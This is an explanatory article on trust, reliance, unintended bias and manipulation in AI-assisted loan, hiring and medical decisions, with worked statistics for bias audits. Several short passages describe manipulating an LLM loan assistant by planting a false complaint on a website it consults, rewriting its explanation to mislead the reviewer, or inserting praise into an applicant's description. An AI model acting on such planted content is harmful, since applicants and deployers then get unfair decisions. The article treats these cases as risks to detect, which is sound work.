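# Trust in AI-Assisted Decisions: Unintended Bias, Manipulation and Monitoring

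## The people and the model in an assisted decision

In AI-assisted decision making, a computer model gives advice and a person makes the decision. It is used in lending, hiring, medicine, the courts and public administration. According to *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), the two are usually combined because full automation raises safety, ethical and legal problems when the stakes are high, while purely manual work wastes time and produces errors. The model may be a simple scoring formula, but increasingly it is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text that can process documents and give advice in ordinary sentences.

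### A loan, from application to outcome

Suppose a bank uses an LLM as its loan assistant, and an applicant wants $40,000 to open a bakery. She is the subject, the person the decision is about. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, and it supplies a description of her: the application form, her account history, a business plan, a reference from a former employer and perhaps web search results. The model returns a recommendation, such as lending $30,000, and a few sentences of explanation. A loan officer, the reviewer, reads both and follows, adjusts or rejects the recommendation.

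The bank learns whether she would repay only if it lends to her, and even then it takes several years. Wrong approvals therefore appear in its records as defaults, but wrong refusals don't appear at all.

The officer trusts the model to some degree, and the model's recommendation expresses some degree of trust in the applicant. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) illustrates the second kind of trust with a bank loan. The sum a model proposes corresponds to a level of trust in the borrower, even if nobody asked the model for a trust score. The paper calls this implicit or emulated trust. The idea extends to the sources the model processes. If a very favorable reference from the employer raises the recommended sum, the output expresses trust in whoever wrote the reference. An officer who sees only the final figure can't tell how much of it depends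 on the applicant's accounts and how much on an unchecked reference.

### What trust consists of

Most of this research starts from a definition of trust that comes from the study of organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party (the trustor) expects the other (the trustee) to do something that matters to the trustor, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the trustee.

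Three perceived qualities of the trustee support that willingness. Ability, which later work often calls competence, is skill within a particular domain, so the applicant may be a very good baker but bad with accounts. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trustor for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. These are the trustworthiness dimensions, and each can vary independently of the others. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who means well but doesn't know whom in the company to approach, and who could seriously damage a protégé's career. They also distinguish predictability from trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees willing to bring him bad news.

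Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. In the 1995 model, the trustor weighs trust against the risk perceived in the situation and takes the risk only if the trust is greater. A recommended loan amount therefore reflects the risk taken more than the trust behind it. The amount also depends on collateral, the interest rate and the size of the business. A large loan against a house worth twice as much may need hardly any trust in the borrower. Isolating implicit trust requires comparing recommendations for different borrowers with these other factors held fixed.

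People rarely ask whether software wishes them well, so describing the officer's trust in the model requires slightly different terms. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on survey work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to distinguish performance trust, which concerns whether something is reliable and capable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. People mostly apply performance trust to machines. Wood shows why this may not be enough with the example of a targeting system that finds enemy vehicles capably and reliably but takes no account of civilians nearby. A loan assistant could likewise forecast defaults very well while treating men and women with identical finances differently, and an officer who had checked only its forecasts would have no reason to notice.

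### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, people conflate trust, trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is a state of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever that person trusts, such as the model's real accuracy. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes the same distinction. Reliance is what the reviewer does with the model's advice.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), described a sequence that leads from trust to reliance. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow. The sequence can break at several points. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), point out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they don't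 much trust. For example, a loan officer with forty files due by evening might report doubts about the system in a questionnaire, while the bank's records show her approving all its recommendations.

Lee and See define calibration as how well trust matches the machine's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They also define resolution, which is how sharply trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular parts of a system. An officer with good specificity might accept the assistant's summary of bank statements but discount its forecast of bread sales.

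Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Both have caused damage for decades. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when its navigation system failed, and paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Over-reliance gets most of the attention, but *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found that under-reliance is more common, with large differences between contexts. How often reviewers agree with a model doesn't measure either failure, because a reviewer may have reached the same answer alone, and the answer may be wrong.

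Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one route to over-reliance. Romeo and Conti describe two kinds of resulting error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt, as when the officer signs a refusal that the accounts plainly contradict. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) separates a weak form, in which people never look at contrary evidence that is easy to find, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The weak form resembles negligence, while in the strong form people surrender their judgement. Showing the officer more evidence would do little to correct the strong form, since she has already seen contrary evidence and set it aside.

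*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found complacency about automation in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. But people don't necessarily defer to machines more than to other people. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants saw numeric predictions about teachers. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and those in the third study, who were civil servants, were less likely to. These results are compatible with automation bias as defined above, because people can check advice too little whoever gives it, but they suggest that part of the problem is deference to advice in general.

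### Sensitive contexts, and three ways to get a figure wrong

A context is sensitive when a wrong or unfair decision can seriously harm someone's health, income, liberty or rights. Sensitivity depends on how a model is used. The same LLM might draft the bakery's menu and assess its owner's loan, and only the loan assessment is sensitive. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) treats automated decisions as a risk to fundamental rights and examines human oversight as a safeguard. According to Wood, simple guidelines are enough to make people competent with low-impact tools, whereas in medicine or war mistakes can kill and decisions are often urgent.

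Suppose the assistant recommends $20,000 for an applicant whose finances support $40,000. It may have made a plain error, such as misreading a digit on a scanned tax return. Another possible cause is unintended bias, a systematic difference in the treatment of groups that the makers and the deployer did not choose and can't justify by the task. For example, the assistant may recommend less for her than for a man with the same file. Recommending less for an applicant with a lower income is different, since assessing income is the task. In Lerman and Dover's loan scenario, most of the models they tested recommended about $5,000 more for men on average. A third possible cause is trust manipulation, which means deliberately raising or lowering trust without a matching change in trustworthiness. A competitor may, for instance, have planted a false complaint about her on a website that the assistant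 consults.

The officer's screen shows $20,000 in every case, but the figure responds differently to changes in the input. Correcting the scan removes the misreading. Changing only the applicant's gender and comparing the outputs, a test known as a paired audit, exposes the bias. Deleting the planted page undoes the manipulation. The categories can overlap. If most of the misreadings are of tax returns in foreign formats, the seemingly unrelated errors are a bias against people with foreign income. Intent alone doesn't make something manipulation. An applicant who adds genuine payslips means to raise the model's trust in her, but she also provides better grounds for that trust.

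Manipulation can also target the officer. Someone can rewrite the assistant's explanation to make a weak recommendation sound well founded, which raises the officer's trust in the model without changing the model's trust in the applicant.

### Can a model trust anyone?

One objection to saying that a model trusts an applicant is that models can't trust. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust largely supports this objection. The trustor must be vulnerable, which means having something to lose, and the model loses nothing if the bakery fails. The trustor must also see the other party as acting with volition, which is why a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but doesn't trust it. Many philosophers would add that trust involves good will, or the possibility of betrayal. *AI and World Models* (2026) states that an LLM "does not feel, or believe, or understand, or prefer",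 and attributes the impression that it does to the human habit of imputing a mind to anything that can hold a conversation. Giubilini, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, asks whether an AI can be a trustor at all and warns against answering yes by quietly changing what the word means.

Researchers who keep the word mostly defend it as useful for prediction. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that may deceive one another, concedes that some research observes a behaviour, gives it a psychological name and then treats the name as proof of a mental state. Its defence borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had goals and beliefs and checking whether that predicts its behaviour. Someone who attributes a goal to an agent after watching the first half of a run can predict the second half far better than someone who doesn't.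 *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar view of belief but notes that it is weaker when applied to LLMs, because their apparent beliefs shift easily with context and a description of a situation can work as an instruction to play a role. For the loan assistant, this means that a level of trust an auditor measures with one prompt may not hold when the bank words its prompt differently.

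Researchers can also study the behaviour without referring to attitudes. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which each had to choose, at three successive stages, between actions such as relying on an imperfect partner, checking its work or helping it. Every action had a numerical cost and the rules specified how the partner behaved, so the lowest-cost course could be calculated exactly. In one scenario, six of the seven models chose to test a junior source, although the test cost 0.30 and cut the expected later loss by only 0.046. Whether or not those models felt suspicious, they checked too much, at a net expected cost of 0.254.

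Attributing implicit trust to a model makes a claim of this kind. It describes a pattern in outputs, in which the recommended sum rises and falls with the model's information about a person when other things stay fixed. The loan still involves the vulnerability in the definition, but the bank bears it, because it let a model advise on how much risk to take. Ordinary usage also already allows the trusted party to be an object. Viehoff (2023) observes that people readily say they trust Google Maps or don't trust a phone's battery. Giubilini's warning still applies to anyone who infers from the pattern that the model has loyalty, suspicion or good will.

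### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Reviewers can trust a model too much or too little, but Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that matching trust to the model's real quality is a poor general goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in foggy country with a storm coming. A decision tool correctly identifies the left path as the shorter one and recommends it. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter there, slips on wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool was well placed, but that is almost no guide to whether the decision was good. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced, and the tool didn't address any of these options.

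The argument draws on a distinction from decision theory between small and large worlds. In a small world, the possible states and consequences are known, and any missing probabilities are knowable. In a large world, people may not fully know the options, the consequences or even their own goals. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration needs a small world because it assumes a known right answer to judge the advice against, a benchmark that doesn't change while the person interacts with the model, and a question that is already settled. Deciding whether to follow a model is also a form of delegation, which is only one strategy among several. Studies that score only the final choice to accept or reject advice overlook help with choosing a strategy or structuring the problem.

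They concede that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and lending includes some. Whether a borrower will miss three payments in two years has a definite answer, at least for people who receive loans. For people the bank refuses, it could in principle find out how many would repay by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally turn down. Predicting repayment is therefore still a small-world problem, although this test would be expensive. But repayment records can't show whether a $40,000 debt is good for this applicant, or whether she would do better to lease an oven and borrow half as much.

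Over-reliance and under-reliance have a strict meaning only where someone can establish which advice was right. Chu and Huang wrote every rule and cost in their scenarios, so they could report that their best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose optimally at all three stages in 314 of 324. A bank has no such rulebook. It can test its officers on past loans with known outcomes, but a good score would not show that they notice when an applicant needs a different loan from the one on the form. Benk and Sokol propose judging how people reach a decision instead, but they admit that this is hard to do and that few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning.

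## How a recommendation expresses trust in a person

Asking a language model how much it trusts people reveals very little. Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, gave nineteen models a questionnaire adapted from research on humans, and all of them reported a high general willingness to trust. Plebe suspects this is because they were trained to give socially acceptable and agreeable answers. The same models differed substantially in simulated situations where they had to decide whether to entrust something to someone. GPT-4o-mini's decisions changed with signs of the person's competence, while Llama-2-7B delegated at about the same rate regardless of those signs. Research on implicit trust therefore relies mainly on decisions, which the earliest studies elicited with a game borrowed from economics.

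### Trust games

In the trust game, a sender receives some money and may pass it to a receiver. The experimenter multiplies whatever the sender passes on, usually by three, and the receiver decides how much, if any, to return. If the sender passes on $10, the receiver gets $30, and both come out ahead if the receiver returns $15. The sender accepts a possible loss that depends on the receiver's choice, which is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust.

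Johnson and Obradovich (2022), in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, played a simplified version with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI. The prompt asked the model to write A or B. If it wrote B, Johnson would buy a fixed number of tokens, the units in which OpenAI charges for its services. If it wrote A, he could choose to buy anything from none to three times that number, so writing A counted as trusting him. The researchers made the offer at 110 different stakes between $5.30 and $16.20, both as a real promise and as a hypothetical question. They also ran a control in which chance, not Johnson, set the payoff for A. They then repeated the experiment with more uniform wording and automated queries.

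| Who sets the payoff for A | Incentive | Choices of A out of 110, original experiment | Choices of A out of 110, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Real | 103 | 77 |
| Johnson | Hypothetical | 26 | 45 |
| Chance | Real | 0 | 0 |
| Chance | Hypothetical | 10 | 3 |

The model almost never chose A when chance set the payoff, so a preference for gambling or for the letter A can't explain why it chose A so often in the trust game. Johnson and Obradovich also point out that a model that only feigned trust should have shown less trust when the stakes were real, but they found that it showed more.

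It is less clear in what sense the incentives were real. The model had no use for tokens and couldn't observe whether Johnson bought any, so its input differed between the two conditions only in the text of the prompt. In the repeat, the gap between real and hypothetical offers shrank from 77 choices to 32, which suggests that phrasing produced much of the original result.

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie and colleagues (2024) had several models play trust games as invented characters and found that GPT-4 played much as people do. Such games are good at showing a general disposition to trust. But a loan officer needs to know which facts about an applicant change the model's recommendation and by how much, which a game against a near-stranger can't show.

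### Putting described people in front of a model

Lerman and Dover, whose loan example introduced the idea of implicit trust, asked models to judge particular people in five scenarios, including lending money to a small-business owner, trusting a babysitter, rating a manager and donating to the founder of a nonprofit. They released the study as a preprint in April 2025, and *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* published it in 2026.

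Each scenario had 144 descriptions of people who varied in age, gender, religion and signs of trustworthiness. The researchers ran every description 12 times on each of five models, which makes 1,728 runs per model in each scenario and 43,200 in all. Repetition is needed because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same applicant can receive a different sum on a second try. About 1,000 people, roughly 200 per scenario, also made the same kinds of decision.

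Each run consisted of three prompts in one session, during which the model read the description, made a decision about the person, such as how much to lend them, and rated their competence, benevolence and integrity on a five-point scale. The decision expresses implicit trust, while the ratings give an explicit opinion on these three dimensions of trustworthiness.

Lerman and Dover then used linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict an outcome from several factors at once. In outline, the equation for one model in one scenario is:

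Y = β₀ + β₁C + β₂B + β₃I + β₄A + β₅G + β₆R + ε

Y is the outcome, which in the loan scenario is a number of dollars, and β₀ is a constant that sets its general level. C, B and I are the ratings for competence, benevolence and integrity. Each of their weights, β₁ to β₃, is the change in the outcome associated with one extra point on that rating when everything else in the equation stays the same. A, G and R stand for age, gender and religion. Their weights are differences between groups, so β₅ is the difference in outcome between a man and a woman with the same ratings, age and religion. The last term, ε, is the variation that the other terms don't explain, including the randomness between runs.

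If the model's recommendations depended only on its assessment of a person's trustworthiness, the weights on age, gender and religion would all be close to zero. The equation also assumes that each factor's effect is simply added to the others. It therefore gives a man the same advantage over a woman whether both have excellent files or poor ones, and a gap that existed only among weak applicants would appear as a smaller gap among all applicants.

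### Competence, integrity and benevolence

Models and people both favored those who seemed competent, honest and well-intentioned, and competence and integrity influenced the models' decisions most. This is somewhat reassuring, because a loan recommendation that rises with the borrower's apparent skill and honesty depends on qualities a bank cares about.

The models' ratings of competence, integrity and benevolence varied much more independently than people's ratings, since a person who thinks well of an applicant tends to rate her highly on everything. *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), a statement Hebrew University issued when the study appeared, compares the models' ratings to separate columns in a spreadsheet. In it, Lerman calls people "messy and holistic" and AI "cleaner, more systematic".

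Either pattern can lead to a bad loan. An officer who is charmed by the baker may overestimate her bookkeeping. A model that rates each dimension separately avoids that mistake, but it may also reduce the loan for low benevolence when kindness has no bearing on repayment. When people's three ratings rise and fall together, a regression cannot easily separate their effects. The weights for individual dimensions are therefore less certain for people than for models, and the evidence that people and models differ is stronger for the ratings than for the weights.

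Competence is not the main factor in every setting. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) used the trust game to estimate what a model expects of players before it has much evidence about them. They showed the model the results of five exchanges and had it predict what fraction of the money the next receiver would give back. They then used its answer to randomly generate five new exchanges, showed it those, and repeated the cycle 30 times. Because only five exchanges pass from one round to the next, the influence of the starting figures fades and the answers settle around the model's own expectation.

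They then varied how the sender was described to GPT-4.1. For a sender low in both warmth and competence, the model predicted that the receiver would return 18.4% of the money. Competence alone raised the figure to 20.1%, warmth alone raised it to 34.5%, and the two together raised it to 44.8%. Warmth had a much larger effect than competence, which mattered mainly when the sender was also warm. A formula based only on these two qualities accounted for 81% of the variation in GPT-4.1's predictions for a list of professions and public figures, including Mahatma Gandhi and Elon Musk.

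This result need not contradict Lerman and Dover, because the two studies put the person in different positions. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the described person has already sent the money, and the model predicts how generously someone else will repay them. The person's competence gives the other party little reason to be generous. A borrower, however, has to earn the money before she can repay it, so her competence directly affects the lender's risk. The warmth measure also combines qualities that Lerman and Dover separate, since honest people and kind people can both seem warm. The weight a model gives a quality in one task is therefore a poor guide to the weight the same model will give it in another.

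Different models also give different results on the same task. Lerman and Dover found that one model sometimes rewarded a trait that another penalised, and that in some cases neither trustworthiness nor demographics predicted a model's decisions well. Yan and colleagues found similar variety among 20 models. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the share that human receivers return, which averages about 37%. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted less, and the predictions of two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, clustered around two separate values. A bank that switches loan assistants may therefore change who gets how much money without anyone deciding to change its lending policy.

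### What age and gender were worth in dollars

Age, gender and religion made little difference in the manager and babysitter scenarios but a large difference in the loan and donation scenarios. This contrast should be read with some caution, because ratings have a maximum and sums of money may not, and because comparing a gap in dollars with a gap in rating points requires accounting for how widely each outcome varies. Still, the financial gaps are large enough to matter to an applicant.

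In the loan scenario, the equation predicts that GPT-5 would recommend about $28,600 more for a 60-year-old man than for a 20-year-old woman of the same religion, even if it rated them identically for competence, benevolence and integrity. Being 60 rather than 20 adds $23,155 to the predicted amount, and being a man rather than a woman adds $5,415.

In the same regression, each point of rated competence is associated with a recommendation roughly $17,000 higher, so the combined gender and age gap equals as much as 1.7 points of competence. If GPT-5 rated the man's competence at 3 out of 5, the young woman would need 4.7 to receive the same recommendation. If it rated him at 4, she would need 5.7, which is above the scale's maximum. Gender alone accounts for about a third of a point, and age for about 1.4 points.

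The gender gap is stronger evidence of unintended bias than the age gap. Gender has no obvious bearing on whether a business will repay a loan when the rest of the file is the same, and $5,415 is close to the average gap in men's favor across most of the models. A 60-year-old, however, may have decades of experience and savings that a short description leaves out, so a lender could defend some difference as an inference about risk. A lender could also infer the opposite, since a 60-year-old has fewer working years left in which to repay. According to Hebrew University, older people usually received the more favorable outcomes, but the pattern sometimes reversed. Without repayment data, nobody can say how much of the $23,155 age gap actual risk would justify, so it would be wrong to treat all of it as bias or to rule bias out.

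Because the equation holds the ratings fixed, the $28,570 gap excludes any effect of bias in the ratings themselves. Suppose GPT-5 rated a young woman less competent than an older man with the same business plan. The lower rating would reduce her loan, but the equation would attribute that reduction to competence rather than include it in the age or gender weight. The total gap could therefore be larger, or smaller if the ratings favored her. According to Hebrew University, the differences appeared even when every other detail was identical, so comparing the average sums for matched descriptions, without the ratings, would give the total. A paired audit works this way, and researchers have applied the method to many other models and tasks.

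The same issue affects religion, which also had a significant effect on the financial outcomes. *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) describes separate work by Israeli researchers, who found that popular chatbots were more likely to associate Jewish people with privilege and dominance and less likely to associate them with warmth and friendliness. Such an association could affect the loan amount directly, in which case the weight on religion would include the effect, or it could reduce the loan by lowering the benevolence rating, in which case the weight would not. The article concerns stereotypes rather than loans, so it offers a possible explanation for the effects of religion but no evidence about their size.

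### Whether models are more biased than people

The university's statement describes "a troubling pattern of amplified bias" and quotes Dover as saying that AI's biases can be "more systematic, more predictable, and sometimes stronger" than humans'. The claim that they can be more predictable is well supported, but it is much harder to establish from this study that they are sometimes stronger.

The problem is that each scenario had about 200 human participants but 1,728 runs of each model. The uncertainty of an estimated gap shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the human estimates would be about three times as uncertain even if people's answers varied no more than a model's. People's answers probably vary more, because they come from different people rather than repeated runs of a single model.

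An invented example shows the effect of sample size. Suppose that loans vary with a standard deviation of $30,000 around the equation's predictions, for people and models alike, and that half of the borrowers are men. The standard error of the gender gap, which is the typical size of its chance error, would then be about $4,240 for 200 people and $1,440 for 1,728 runs of the model. A gap of $5,415 would be 3.8 standard errors from zero for the model, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The same gap among the people would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and most researchers would report it as not significant. A reader who counted significant results would conclude that the model was biased and the people weren't, although both had favored men by the same amount.

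The actual results have a similar problem, because some of the human weights are as large as the models' but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A proper test would compare the two gaps directly and account for the uncertainty in both. In the invented example, even if the human estimate were exactly zero, it would differ from the model's $5,415 by only 1.2 standard errors, so the data still couldn't show that the model was more biased.

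Averaging can also hide individual bias. If half the participants favored men by $10,000 and the other half favored women by $10,000, the human gap would be zero even though every participant was strongly biased. The average over 200 people therefore understates the bias an applicant might face from a single loan officer. It is still the right figure for a bank that wants to know the total effect on its customers. By that measure, a model's consistency is a disadvantage, because an assistant that takes $5,000 off women's loans does so in every branch, with no opposing bias to offset it.

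Consistency also makes a model's bias easier to find. Researchers can test a model on 1,728 applications in an afternoon and measure a gap of a few thousand dollars fairly precisely. The same test wouldn't work on a loan officer, who would get tired and soon guess its purpose. So the study is strong evidence that some models treat demographic groups differently in financial decisions, but rather weak evidence that people are less biased.

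### What the weights depend on

All these figures come from one wording of each prompt. Running a description 12 times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't show what the model would answer if the prompt asked for a maximum safe loan instead of a recommended one, or told it to act as a cautious banker. Johnson and Obradovich's counts changed a good deal when they reworded their prompts, so the $5,415 may be higher, lower or absent in a bank's own system.

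Collecting the ratings and the decision in the same session causes another problem. A language model's answers depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so an early answer can make later ones more consistent with it. A model that has just recommended a large loan may rate the borrower as highly competent partly because of that recommendation, which would make competence look more influential than it is. The 1.7-point comparison depends on the weight for competence, so if the true weight were smaller, the demographic gap would be equivalent to more than 1.7 points. Collecting the ratings in a fresh session would show how much this matters. The gaps between groups are less susceptible to this problem because the researchers fixed the applicant's age and gender before the model answered anything.

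The study also mixes model versions of different ages and capabilities, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between two of them comes from the company that made them, their size or their date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after the preprint appeared, so the early and late versions of the study cover different sets of models. The main pattern held up through that change, which counts in its favor. But each weight is specific to one model, so a deployer that updates its assistant can't assume that the old figures still apply.

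Lerman and Dover's 2025 preprint called for monitoring biases, and how models' trust develops, to prevent unintended and potentially harmful outcomes in applications where trust matters. Hebrew University's statement of April 2026 is milder. It presents the findings as a call for awareness rather than a warning against AI, and its most practical point is Lerman's remark that "which model you use really matters". That helps a bank choosing an assistant, but the earlier advice is more useful to a bank that has already chosen one. Johnson and Obradovich had suggested similar monitoring in 2022. They proposed replaying their trust game as developers retrained a model, to see whether its behaviour toward people had changed.

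The preprint's summary and the university's statement focus on bias and omit manipulation, although the results are relevant to it. If a model consistently gives competence a large weight, anyone who can edit an applicant's description, including the applicant, can guess that adding a sentence praising the applicant's competence would help.

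## Measuring unintended bias in models that judge people

Researchers look for unintended bias in two main ways. In a paired audit, they change only one attribute of a person and see whether the model's judgment changes. In an outcome audit, they collect a system's decisions about real people and compare how often it selected members of each group. Researchers can run a paired audit before anyone uses the model, because they can invent the people. An outcome audit needs records from a system in use, but those records reflect all the ways real applicants differ, most of which an invented pair leaves out.

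### Paired audits

The method comes from economists who sent employers invented job applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the test with fourteen language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. Both candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The models saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

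The race gap is the percentage of White-named candidates who received a yes minus the percentage of Black-named candidates who did. Pairs in which both candidates received the same answer cancel out. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate succeeded, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and n the total, then:

gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names. If names made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions should divide about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even division:

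χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The result here is about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

The gap is an average, so it can be close to zero even when the attribute changes many individual decisions. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate how urgently emergency patients needed care, and swapped the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 cases. GPT-4.1-Nano changed its rating in 9.9% of pairs and Nemotron-3-Super in 43.8%, but Nemotron's changes went in both directions almost equally, with a slight disadvantage for men. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent than the man 2.15 times as often as the reverse. A hospital has reason to reject Nemotron because its ratings are unstable, and DeepSeek because its ratings put women at a disadvantage.

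### Bias, noise and sample size

A model may also change its answer when asked the same question again. The share of answers that change on repetition is the noise floor, and a difference between groups is hard to interpret without it. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite measurements by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their clinical decisions on repetition. Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added short demographic descriptions to medical exam questions, and 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. That is within the range Bellibatlu and colleagues found from repetition alone, so it doesn't show how many answers changed because of the demographic descriptions.

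In their pain audit, Young and Matthews gave 17 models cases of patients in pain, varied the patient's race and sex, and compared each version with the same case about a White man. About 69 of the 1,386 comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they adjusted for the number of tests, and no difference remained significant. For cases written by clinicians, they could also show that 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were smaller than a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, which is stronger evidence of little bias than the lack of significant differences.

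Their evidence on opioids is weaker, because yes-or-no decisions need much larger samples. The smallest difference that a paired audit has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × s / √n

Here n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If a quarter of pairs receive different answers, s is about 0.5, and an audit with 30 pairs can reliably detect only gaps of 26 percentage points or more. Detecting a gap of 2 points, like GPT-3.5-turbo's, would take about 4,900 pairs. The first part of the pain audit had 30 or 60 pairs for each comparison, and it couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points in how often models recommended strong opioids. Differences between models were far larger, with the White man receiving the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

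Other medical questions do produce differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes work by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 demographic versions each. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, an audit of ten models, the odds of such a recommendation were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for the control group. Homelessness might be a legitimate reason to offer more support, so measuring how much of a gap is bias requires deciding what the right recommendation would have been.

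### Outcome audits and the four-fifths rule

Suppose an employer's model recommends 60 of 200 male applicants and 45 of 200 female applicants for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

The ratio takes no account of sample size, so auditors also test whether the difference is statistically significant:

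z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The two selection rates are s₁ and s₂, the group sizes are n₁ and n₂, and p is the overall selection rate, here 105 / 400. This gives a z of 1.70, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The employer fails the four-fifths rule, but a fair process could plausibly produce a gap this large by chance. With the same rates and about 265 applicants in each group, the difference would be significant.

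The ratio also doesn't show the cause of a gap. If more of the men held a licence that the job requires, a fair model would select more men. If the women were better qualified on average, equal selection rates could hide a bias against them. A paired audit removes these differences by giving both versions the same qualifications.

### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually large outcome audit. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other companies, covering about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model (not a language model) to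 distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the relevant role from those of random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who play like the employees, and employers are unlikely to consider anyone it doesn't recommend.

Across all positions, the tool recommended White applicants 58.3% of the time and Black applicants 52.5% of the time, an impact ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers examined each position separately, the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was significant in 10.62% of positions for Black applicants and 5.32% for Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains the discrepancy with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so its average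 could look fair even though its finance recommendations weren't.

The positions with adverse results for Black applicants received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The summary rounds the first figure to 26% and presents it as a share of applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications.

The disparities appeared even though the games don't overtly include demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The researchers probably undercounted them, since about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. The results are a good reason to investigate these positions, but they don't show whether a fairer test would have served the employers equally well.

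The tool also rejected some people everywhere they applied. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If the tool had rejected people independently at each position, at the average rate of 41.8%, roughly 3% would have been rejected from all four and about 1 in 6,000 from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues used a more exact baseline, with each position's own rejection rate, and still found significantly more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

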